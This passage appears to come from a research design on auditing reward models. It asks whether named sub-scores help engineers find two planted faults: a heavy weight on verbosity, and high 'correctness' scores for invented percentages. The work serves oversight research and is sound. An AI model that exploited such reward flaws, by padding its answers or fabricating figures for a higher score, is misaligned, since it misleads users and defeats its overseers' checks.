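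For any given fault, the claim that named scores help would fail if engineers who saw correctly named scores did not find the fault significantly more often than those who saw only the total. With groups this size, a difference under about 18 percentage points would not be significant, so a failure would rule out a large benefit but not a small one. The claim would also fail if shuffled names worked as well as correct ones, because any benefit would then come from the extra numbers rather than the names.

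The two faults may well give different results. Engineers can read a large weight on verbosity directly, so the named scores should make that fault easier to find. Invented percentages, however, would receive a high "correctness" score, which could reassure engineers who would otherwise have been suspicious. If engineers who saw the correct names found this second fault less often than those who saw only the total, the labels would be making the audit worse.
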